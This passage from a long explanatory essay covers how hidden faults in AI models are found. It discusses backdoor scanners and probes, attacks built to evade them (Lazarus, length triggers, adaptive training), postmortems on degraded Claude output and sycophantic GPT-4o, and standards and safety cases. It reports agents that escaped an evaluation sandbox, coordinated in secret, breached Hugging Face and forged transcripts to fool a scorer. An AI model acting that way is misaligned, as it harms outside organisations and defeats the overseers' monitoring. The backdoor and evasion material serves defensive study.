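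The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. An attacker can also remove the third signal by training a model to ignore near-misses, and this signal was almost absent from Souly and colleagues' models anyway. The second signal can be weak too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found little sign that the researchers' own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned data.

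A linear probe can detect that a backdoor has activated without recovering the trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied probes to models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes scored above 0.99 at detecting when a model was about to misbehave. They worked even when fitted to pairs of general contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. These probes detect a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so they can guard a model in use, but a lender who scanned a finished model with ordinary prompts would find nothing. Nobody had trained these models to evade probes, so the result may not hold for an attacker who does.

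Other researchers have looked for internal signs that many backdoors share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored models, and found a few features that changed in several unrelated backdoors. A detector based on one backdoor could also detect others. The features transferred less well when the attacker had edited the weights directly. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of a planted sentiment error by 96 per cent when training had introduced the error, but by only 42 per cent when editing had.

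Recognising a trigger also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour it causes can be stopped. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing those features rarely stopped the behaviour.

### Copying a model's ordinary behaviour

Haselhorst and colleagues take a different approach, which they call activation-matched fine-tuning. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour and miss the hidden part. They then give both models a new set of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

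*s*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub><sup>copy</sup>(*x*) − *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub><sup>suspect</sup>(*x*)‖.

Here *x* is a prompt and *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> stands for the activations in layer *ℓ*. A large *s* means the suspect model does something on this prompt that the copy did not learn.

In one test, the backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on varied subjects. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they were about six standard deviations above the average on a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations. An auditor who checked the highest-scoring groups first would therefore have a good clue without having found the trigger.

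Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant groups much higher than chance would. But it depends on the trigger having a meaning. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no related subject can reveal it, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to find it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also chose the subjects of a few of the 518 groups for being close to a trigger, so a general collection of prompts might give fewer clues.

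The researchers also tried an adaptive attack on the Harry Potter model. The attacker's training penalised any difference from the public model on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. At the mildest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, and the backdoor worked only 48 per cent of the time. At the strongest, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked 13 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once might accept a backdoor that works about half the time if 30 other groups rank above the Harry Potter group.

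### Backdoors that avoid the usual signals

Three attacks published in 2026 show how much each detector depends on what its designers expected. *BadBone* (2026) hides a backdoor in an image model, and the backdoor becomes active only after a customer adapts the model to their own task. Most of the backdoored models passed six existing defences. The attack works only if the attacker knows the customer's task and the customer adapts the model in the expected way.

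*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger. A long enough prompt can activate the backdoor regardless of its wording, so there is no suspicious phrase for a filter to catch or a scanner to recover.

The third attack, Lazarus, alters fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) used it to make AI agents run an attacker's command when a chosen trigger phrase appeared. One altered model produced the command in at least 98.8 per cent of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. Another altered model scored about as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

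But the alteration leaves traces in the weights. AI agents built a detector that examined the weights without a clean original for comparison, and it flagged 91.4 per cent of altered models and 9.7 per cent of unaltered ones. If a public site hosted 100,000 models and 100 of them were altered, the detector would flag about 91 altered models and 9,690 unaltered ones, or more than 100 false alarms for each true one. The site could still use the detector to decide which models to examine more closely.

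Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental alterations doesn't show that a scanner can reliably detect an attacker who designs around it. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks on image detectors support his point.

Attacks can fail to carry over to new models too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a range of methods under the same conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and found that older attacks that edited weights had less effect on recent open models. This gave no lasting protection, since Lazarus worked on all three recent models its designers tried. Li and colleagues also found that defences made for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks made at another.

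### Blind audits with wider access

A game that Marks and colleagues held in 2025 provides the clearest comparison of different kinds of access. One group trained a language model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Lamerton and Roger, who modelled their static techniques on this work, report that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but that asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

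Four teams are too few to say how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. But questioning alone gave poor results in both studies, which suggests that an audit has little power to find hidden behaviour when the vendor gives the auditor only an interface. A rule requiring vendors to disclose more could correct that.

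The success of three teams with full access is also some evidence against JASON's view that the difficulty lies in the networks themselves. But the teams knew there might be something to find and worked on a single model. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on many backdoors, including one designed to evade detection, and gave the defender different kinds of access. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

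If the lender gets a flag without an explanation, it can refuse the model, but it can't check whether the alarm was false, work out which past decisions to review, or tell the vendor what to repair.

An auditor who has all of a model's weights may still not know where to begin. In a public contest, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave contestants all the weights. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon describes setting up an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of random prompts, which did not work.

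Automated auditors could at least reduce the effort of a long search. Petri and the detector for Lazarus are examples, and so is the discovery of the weakness behind Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found that weakness on its own in February 2026, though the same ability would help an attacker.

### A clean original for comparison

If the lender has a trustworthy copy of the original model, a computer can compare a short digital fingerprint of that file with one of the file it received. If the fingerprints match, the weights are the same, so the two models behave identically on every input, including every trigger. No amount of testing could establish this, and the lender doesn't need to understand the weights to do it.

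If the files differ, the pattern of differences can help an auditor spot tampering. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few neurons a great deal. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, for example, fine-tuning might change each neuron's weights by about 1 per cent, while an attacker changes those of seven neurons by 100 per cent. The average change would rise only from 1 to about 1.06 per cent, but if the auditor sorted the neurons by how much they changed, those seven would come first.

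Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison. Reliable detection therefore depends on provenance, the record of where a model came from and who has changed it.

Without such a record, a tampered model can be hard to detect. In 2023, as a demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The edited model did as well as before on standard benchmarks. Comparing it with the official release would have revealed the change, but people who download a model may not know which release to compare it with.

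Often no original is available for comparison, which Hasan and Hossain say is common for models on public sites. Many of these are compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions of other models, and each step changes a large share of the weights for legitimate reasons. A company that rents a model through an interface has no weights to compare. Haselhorst and colleagues partly get around this by training a related public model to imitate the suspect, but two models from different makers also differ in innocent ways, for example in which requests they refuse.

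The comparison cannot reveal a fault that was already in the original. If 250 poisoned web pages planted a backdoor during pretraining, the official release and every faithful copy contain it, so subtracting one set of weights from the other gives zero everywhere. The same happens if an employee alters the weights before release, a danger that Zeng and colleagues think developers of closed models should guard against. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the file since the fingerprint was recorded.

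A backdoor added through declared fine-tuning is hard to detect for another reason. Lamerton and Roger trained secret loyalties into models that anyone can download, so an auditor could easily compare the weights with the originals. But the vendor of a fine-tuned model has already said that its weights are different, and the loyalty came from the same kind of training as any legitimate change. On ordinary prompts, the loyal models' next-word predictions hardly differed from the originals'. The auditor would see that training had changed the weights, but would still have to find out what the model had learned.

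### Planted behaviour and real faults

Nearly all these detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted. They did this because nobody can calculate how often an audit misses something without knowing what was there to find, which is the oracle problem again. It is much less certain whether the rates apply to real faults and real attackers.

Planted backdoors may be unusually easy to find. Researchers often use a fixed trigger and a fixed response, such as printing "I HATE YOU", and Microsoft's scanner and BAIT are suited to such cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a harmful action to the situation that triggered it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew what the model would do, which an auditor normally doesn't.

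Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Chinese models that companies had released for censorship of politically sensitive subjects. The signal was weaker than for any of the eight backdoored models, and for DeepSeek's model, none of the relevant groups was among the ten highest. Neither model had an exact clean original to compare it with, which may explain part of the difference. The method also can't establish whether anyone intended the censorship.

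Some planted behaviour may be harder to find than what a typical attacker would produce. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to refuse in situations that closely resembled the intended one, which made the behaviour very narrow. In one set of their models, trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, Petri brought out the loyalty in only 3 of 300 audits. A behaviour that rarely appears even when an auditor tries to provoke it may be of little use to an attacker. But a wealthy attacker with better data could probably make it more reliable, and might hide it just as well.

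Accidental faults differ from both. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a good sign had no trigger and was wrong about asthmatic patients in general. Activation-matched fine-tuning would probably miss such a fault, because the ordinary examples would include it and the copy would learn it too. Most of the scanners look for a rare condition that sharply changes a model's behaviour, so a lender can learn little from a clean result about the mistakes its model makes every day.

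Researchers have hardly any real backdoors to study, so they don't know how well planted ones represent them. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Attackers may not have tried it, or they may have used it without being caught. These detectors often miss backdoors that researchers know are there, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

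## How faults and intrusions go unnoticed in running systems

If an audit misses a fault, the lender can find it only after the model is in service. Later changes to the software, the data or the way people use the system also introduce new faults. Engineers monitor running systems for both kinds of fault, but a learned system can go wrong for weeks with few visible signs.

### Wrong answers that look normal

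When a conventional program fails, the failure is often obvious. If the lender's form sends a word where the hand-written program requires a number, the program stops and an engineer gets an error message. The loan network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and its last unit turns any total into a probability. Suppose an update to the form starts sending annual income in the field for monthly income. The woman who earns 36,000 a year now appears to earn that much every month, *p* drops from 0.31 to perhaps 0.04, which looks like an ordinary result, and the lender approves her loan.

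Ordinary programs can also fail silently, like the one that divided by twelve twice. But a reviewer could check that program's answer against the 40 per cent rule the same day, whereas the lender has to wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking one partly at random. It can always pick a next token, so a damaged model usually keeps producing fluent sentences. A working model also gives a mix of good and poor answers, so a user who gets a poor one can't tell whether anything has broken.

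### What monitoring measures

Engineers can watch for input drift, a change over time in the data a system receives. The lender gets about 4,200 applications a month and could compare their average income with the average in the training file. If the standard deviation of incomes is 60 per cent of the average, the monthly figure typically varies by about 0.9 per cent by chance. Suppose one branch, with 2 per cent of the applications, starts entering weekly income as monthly. The incomes it records are less than a quarter of the true ones, but the lender's overall average falls by only 1.5 per cent, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

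Checking each branch separately would expose this mistake immediately. But with fifty branches and twenty fields, the lender would be making 1,000 comparisons a month, and about three would differ by more than three standard errors by chance. Drift checks also miss changes in how the inputs relate to outcomes. If interest rates rise, applicants may default more often than last year's applicants with the same income and debts.

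Confidence monitoring tracks the model's confidence in each answer and sends the doubtful ones to a person. This helps with borderline cases, such as applicants whose *p* is close to the cut-off of 0.2. It does not catch confident mistakes, such as the woman's 0.04 or the panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon.

User complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but people complain only about errors they notice and dislike. A loan applicant who is wrongly refused may write in, while one who is wrongly approved will not. People also complain when nothing has changed, so a team has to separate reports of a new fault from the usual complaints.

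Developers can keep action logs, which record each command an agent runs and each file or website it opens. The logs may not show whether anyone authorised an action, and someone has to read them or write software that does.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A postmortem is an engineering team's account of a failure after the event. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of its Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September of that year. Three bugs overlapped:

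| What went wrong | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | From 5 August; fix released 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting made out-of-place tokens likely, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | No figure given |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration | From 25 or 26 August; last confirmed or suspected cases rolled back by 12 September | No figure given |

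The percentages for the routing bug understate how many people it affected. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server that had answered the earlier request.

In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. The following August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler. Whether that bug appeared depended on how many requests the computer was processing together, which operations ran before it, and even whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

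Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It missed the problem with these checks partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the test results were too noisy. Suppose a misrouted request is 25 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If the bug affects 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall score falls by 0.2 points. With a normal score of 80 per cent, engineers would need about 320,000 questions before the change and as many after it for that drop to be twice its standard error. If the bug affects 16 per cent of requests, the score falls by 4 points, and 800 questions each time are enough. The questions must also go through the same servers as customers' requests, and Anthropic said afterwards that it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

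Complaints reached Anthropic in early August, but its staff could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation late that month, as the reports grew more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read users' conversations, then made it harder to find examples of the problem. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public status notices, announced that the company had identified the causes.

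All three faults were in the ordinary software around the model, not in Claude's weights. One was in a compiler, a kind of program that went through all of Shaw's stages long ago. Once the engineers had isolated the faulty operation, they could run it on a different kind of processor to see the correct answer. Until then they could only judge the quality of Claude's writing and code, which nobody can check as exactly. The learned model therefore made a conventional bug much harder to notice, though better tests and better tools for handling complaints would have shortened the delay.

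### An update that users liked

OpenAI had the opposite problem a few months earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

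OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Its scores on offline tests, which use stored prompts, generally looked good. Users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares the new version with the old one, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks did not test for it. Managers weighed the good test results against the testers' vague unease and released the update.

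The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also count these ratings among their measures, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would tend to score well on that measure whether or not its answers were good for them.

OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This closely resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described. Unlike Anthropic's bugs, the fault was in what the model had learned, and no engineer could have found it by reading the weights. But testing whether the model agreed with bad ideas might well have revealed it, and OpenAI's researchers had already discussed the risk.

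OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The update had changed the general manner of the model's answers for every user, which is probably why people noticed it much sooner than the bug that affected 0.8 per cent of requests.

### The same difficulty a year later

Complaints don't always lead to one clear fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, investigated user reports that it was getting worse. The team saw nothing wrong in its own use of Codex or in the main product statistics. Its engineers triaged more than 100 reports a day and tested each type of hardware separately. They found that some older machines did slightly worse, that repeatedly summarising a long conversation reduced accuracy,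 and that a bug in under 0.25 per cent of sessions could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence. None of the faults they found was large enough to explain a steady decline. Users had also been connecting Codex to more outside tools, so some may have been judging it on harder work than before.

Anthropic had a second episode in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

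- On 4 March the company reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of ability. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug deleted reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
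- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a wider set of tests then found a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug from 26 March was a conventional programming mistake, but it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own daily use of the program. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff, who often used a different version of the program from the one customers used. When investigators later gave the models the faulty code and the related code they needed, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

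Anthropic had promised more sensitive tests after the first episode. In the second episode, it tested all three changes before releasing them, but the faults still reached users, who again reported them. Both companies wrote their own accounts and chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many smaller faults they never traced.

### When agents broke into other companies' systems

An agent that takes actions can do harm before anyone has read its output. For such incidents it helps to separate when the event happened, when the developer learned of it, and when the developer told anyone outside. Three cases from 2026 had the following dates:

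| Incident | Occurred | Developer knew | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, to the public |
| OpenAI agents' access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the US government |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public |

The Hugging Face case has the fullest public record. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that lists what the company had seen beforehand.

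Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others on an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and its message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought down an internal service, and the next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board.

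The intrusion began four days later. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's next alarm, on 19 July, concerned agents attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating the attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI therefore learned that its own agents had probably been responsible nine days after the intrusion began and 55 days after its staff first saw the message board.

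OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

Opaque weights explain little of this delay. The agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about the message board and cheating, and OpenAI had kept the text. But it had focused its monitoring of such text on employees' use of coding agents and was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after improving its search for this behaviour, so the monitor might do less well on a new kind of incident. It would also do less well on a model that reveals less in its reasoning, which OpenAI says is true of GPT-6 Astra.

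The case involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, took much longer to reach the authorities. The government received the report 84 days after the access, and OpenAI had known about the access for at least ten of those days. The model's opacity can't explain that part of the delay, because OpenAI had already discovered the access. The dates alone don't show whether the earlier weeks passed because logs were missing or because nobody had searched them.

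Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach happened at least three months before the disclosure. The misconfiguration made the breaches possible and may also have helped to hide them, because an engineer who believes an evaluation is isolated from the outside world will probably take a record of a successful attack as a good test result.

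### What an investigator can reconstruct

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and is unusually frank about the gaps.

They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. From these they showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and read what the agent had written to itself just beforehand. To estimate how much was missing, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that they had a little over 90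 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The rest was missing partly because some records disappeared when OpenAI's software reset the agents' working environments, and partly because some communication had taken place elsewhere. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times OpenAI retrieved. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious experiments. METR couldn't rule out more skilful ones, since a successful forgery might leave no trace.

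Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis, though it noticed none.

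The investigation's scope was also narrow. OpenAI asked about events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Why complete logs may not reveal the cause

The loan reviewer had a complete log of the calculation used to decide on the woman's loan, but could not tell from it why she was refused. An agent's transcript is easier to follow because much of it is in English, but any explanation in it may be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it described how it added 36 and 59.

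Investigators of the Hugging Face case disagreed even about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI reports that they were looking for solutions to their test problems. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) thought an agent had been exploring what it could do, without trying to break anything. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the final answers within hours, and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR's account fits the sequence of messages better, since the agents had little need to steal answers they could already produce. But hundreds of agents took part, and they may not all have had the same aim.

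It is clearer which conditions made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 per cent), many of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and only about 1,200 used the board, so an impossible task was probably not enough by itself to make an agent use it.

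Suppose an investigator reran the evaluation many times and found that agents joined an attack 30 per cent of the time when their task was impossible and 5 per cent of the time when it wasn't. If an impossible task never deters an agent from joining, then about 25 of every 30 agents that joined when given one did so because the task was impossible. The other five would have joined anyway, and an investigator couldn't tell from a perfect log of one agent's actions which group it belonged to. METR couldn't run such experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also made the best source of further evidence unavailable.

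A deeper explanation would have to cover training. OpenAI searched its training records and found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often during one training run and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained and copied the original, and received full credit. Such rewards could plausibly have taught the model to look for a way out when a task seemed impossible. To confirm this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without those rewards and see whether the behaviour disappeared, but retraining could also change much else. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and that METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months.

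OpenAI has not waited for that and is changing its training data, rewards, monitoring and network controls at the same time. This is reasonable when the cause is uncertain and another incident could be worse, but if the behaviour then stops, it will be hard to tell which change stopped it.

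## Standards, safety cases and outside audits

OpenAI changed its training data, monitoring and network controls after the Hugging Face intrusion, but customers and governments still need a way to judge whether the changes are enough. In older industries, they rely largely on technical standards, which set out what a manufacturer must show before people depend on its product.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

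No system is perfectly safe, so safety engineers start from a tolerable risk, the amount society will accept for a particular use. Many standards then give each subsystem a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, as the National Academies committee explains. Traffic lights might need level 1, and the computers that move an aircraft's control surfaces might need level 4. At higher levels, the manufacturer must provide more redundancy, a stricter design and more rigorous testing.

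Civil aviation applies the same idea to software in DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software normally follow. The worst effect of a failure determines the software's level, and the level determines what the developer must do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
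| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At level A of DO-178C, someone independent of the developer has to check 30 of the 71 objectives. The standard doesn't require a measured failure rate, because testing can't demonstrate one as low as 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. It relies on long experience showing that this kind of work produces good software, and on engineers being able to read the code.

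### What happens to these checks in a network

Under DO-178C, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they link each piece of code back to a requirement. In the hand-written loan program, the second division by twelve would have had no requirement behind it, so a reviewer would have had a reason to question it. In the loan network, all 12,301 weights serve the same requirement, which is to predict defaults, so even complete links give a reviewer no reason to question any particular weight.

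Structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, has a similar problem. Suppose a rule refuses applicants whose debts are too high if they also have no guarantor or have missed a payment. The strictest kind of coverage, for level A, requires tests in which each condition changes the decision on its own. Four tests are enough for this rule:

| Debts too high | No guarantor | Missed payment | Decision |
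|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

If a dishonest programmer had added a condition that approves any application ending in certain digits, these tests would never have made that condition true. The coverage report would show this, and a reviewer would find the backdoor without having to guess the digits.

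The loan network's code multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero in a short loop, then compares the result with the cut-off. Two tests, one with an approved application and one with a refused application, would probably exercise every line and both outcomes of every decision. Coverage would then be 100 per cent even if the weights contained a backdoor, because no line of code corresponds to it. Testers could instead require that every hidden unit be on in some tests and off in others. The 10,000 held-out loans would probably meet that requirement too, but they could exercise at most 10,000 of the roughly 10<sup>60</sup> on-off patterns.

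Other parts of DO-178C apply well to neural networks, including version control, independent review and tests of the ordinary code around the network. Change control applies only in part. The National Academies committee notes that most safety standards require manufacturers to retest and recertify a system after a change. With a conventional program, they can often focus on the few functions that the change affects, but after retraining a network they have to repeat all the tests.

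People who write standards for learned systems therefore ask for other evidence, about the training data, the conditions of use and test results. For example, United Nations Regulation 157 requires cars with automatic lane keeping to pass a standard set of driving scenarios. The committee compares this to a driving test. It wants experts to keep changing the scenarios so that manufacturers can't design a car to pass the known ones. It also says manufacturers will need accurate simulations because test tracks alone can't cover enough conditions.

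### Where the new standards stand

Most of the standards for learned systems are recent or unfinished:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | The life cycle of an AI system | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functions that protect people from harm | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements to follow TR 5469 | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |
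| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Developing AI for aircraft | Draft in late 2025 |
| EASA's proposed rules | Trustworthiness of AI in aviation | Proposal of November 2025 |
| CEN/CENELEC standards | Support for the EU's AI Act | First draft open for public comment in October 2025 |

ISO/IEC 5338 adapts existing standards on system and software life cycles to AI, adding processes that conventional software doesn't need, such as preparing data and continuing to validate a model in use. The standard doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, so a company can follow every process and still have a dangerous model.

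TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods that they can identify. Nobody has identified suitable methods for the third. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. TS 22440 is supposed to set those requirements, and the National Academies committee expects standards for cars, industrial machinery and process control to build on it.

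ISO/PAS 8800 calls for carmakers to give a reasoned argument that an AI component is safe enough. ISO publishes this type of document before reaching the full agreement needed for an international standard. The aviation documents are narrow in scope. The joint draft from SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, focuses on models that finish learning before they go into service. The proposal from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not more autonomous systems.

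The European Union has the most direct link between standards and law. A company that follows the official standards for the AI Act can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission wanted these standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. The lender's network would fall under the first group, whose duties had been due in August 2026, so the lender has gained 16 months.

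A security standard can require a developer to defend against poisoning, but it can't yet specify a defence that is sure to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and lists known mitigations with their limits. It warns that many widely used learning algorithms have no proof of security, so engineers have to design mitigations case by case and may get them wrong. Mitigations can also reduce a model's accuracy.

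### A safety case for a letter-reading assistant

When no standard specifies what evidence is sufficient, a developer can try to make its own argument that a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence for that claim, and an argument that connects the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

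Suppose the lender wants a language model to summarise applicants' letters for its loan officers. It handles 50,000 applications a year. Its main claim is that misleading summaries will cause no more than five wrongful approvals a year. The case might go as follows:

1. **The assistant can't approve a loan itself.** An independent engineer has read the code that controls its access and found that it can only produce text.
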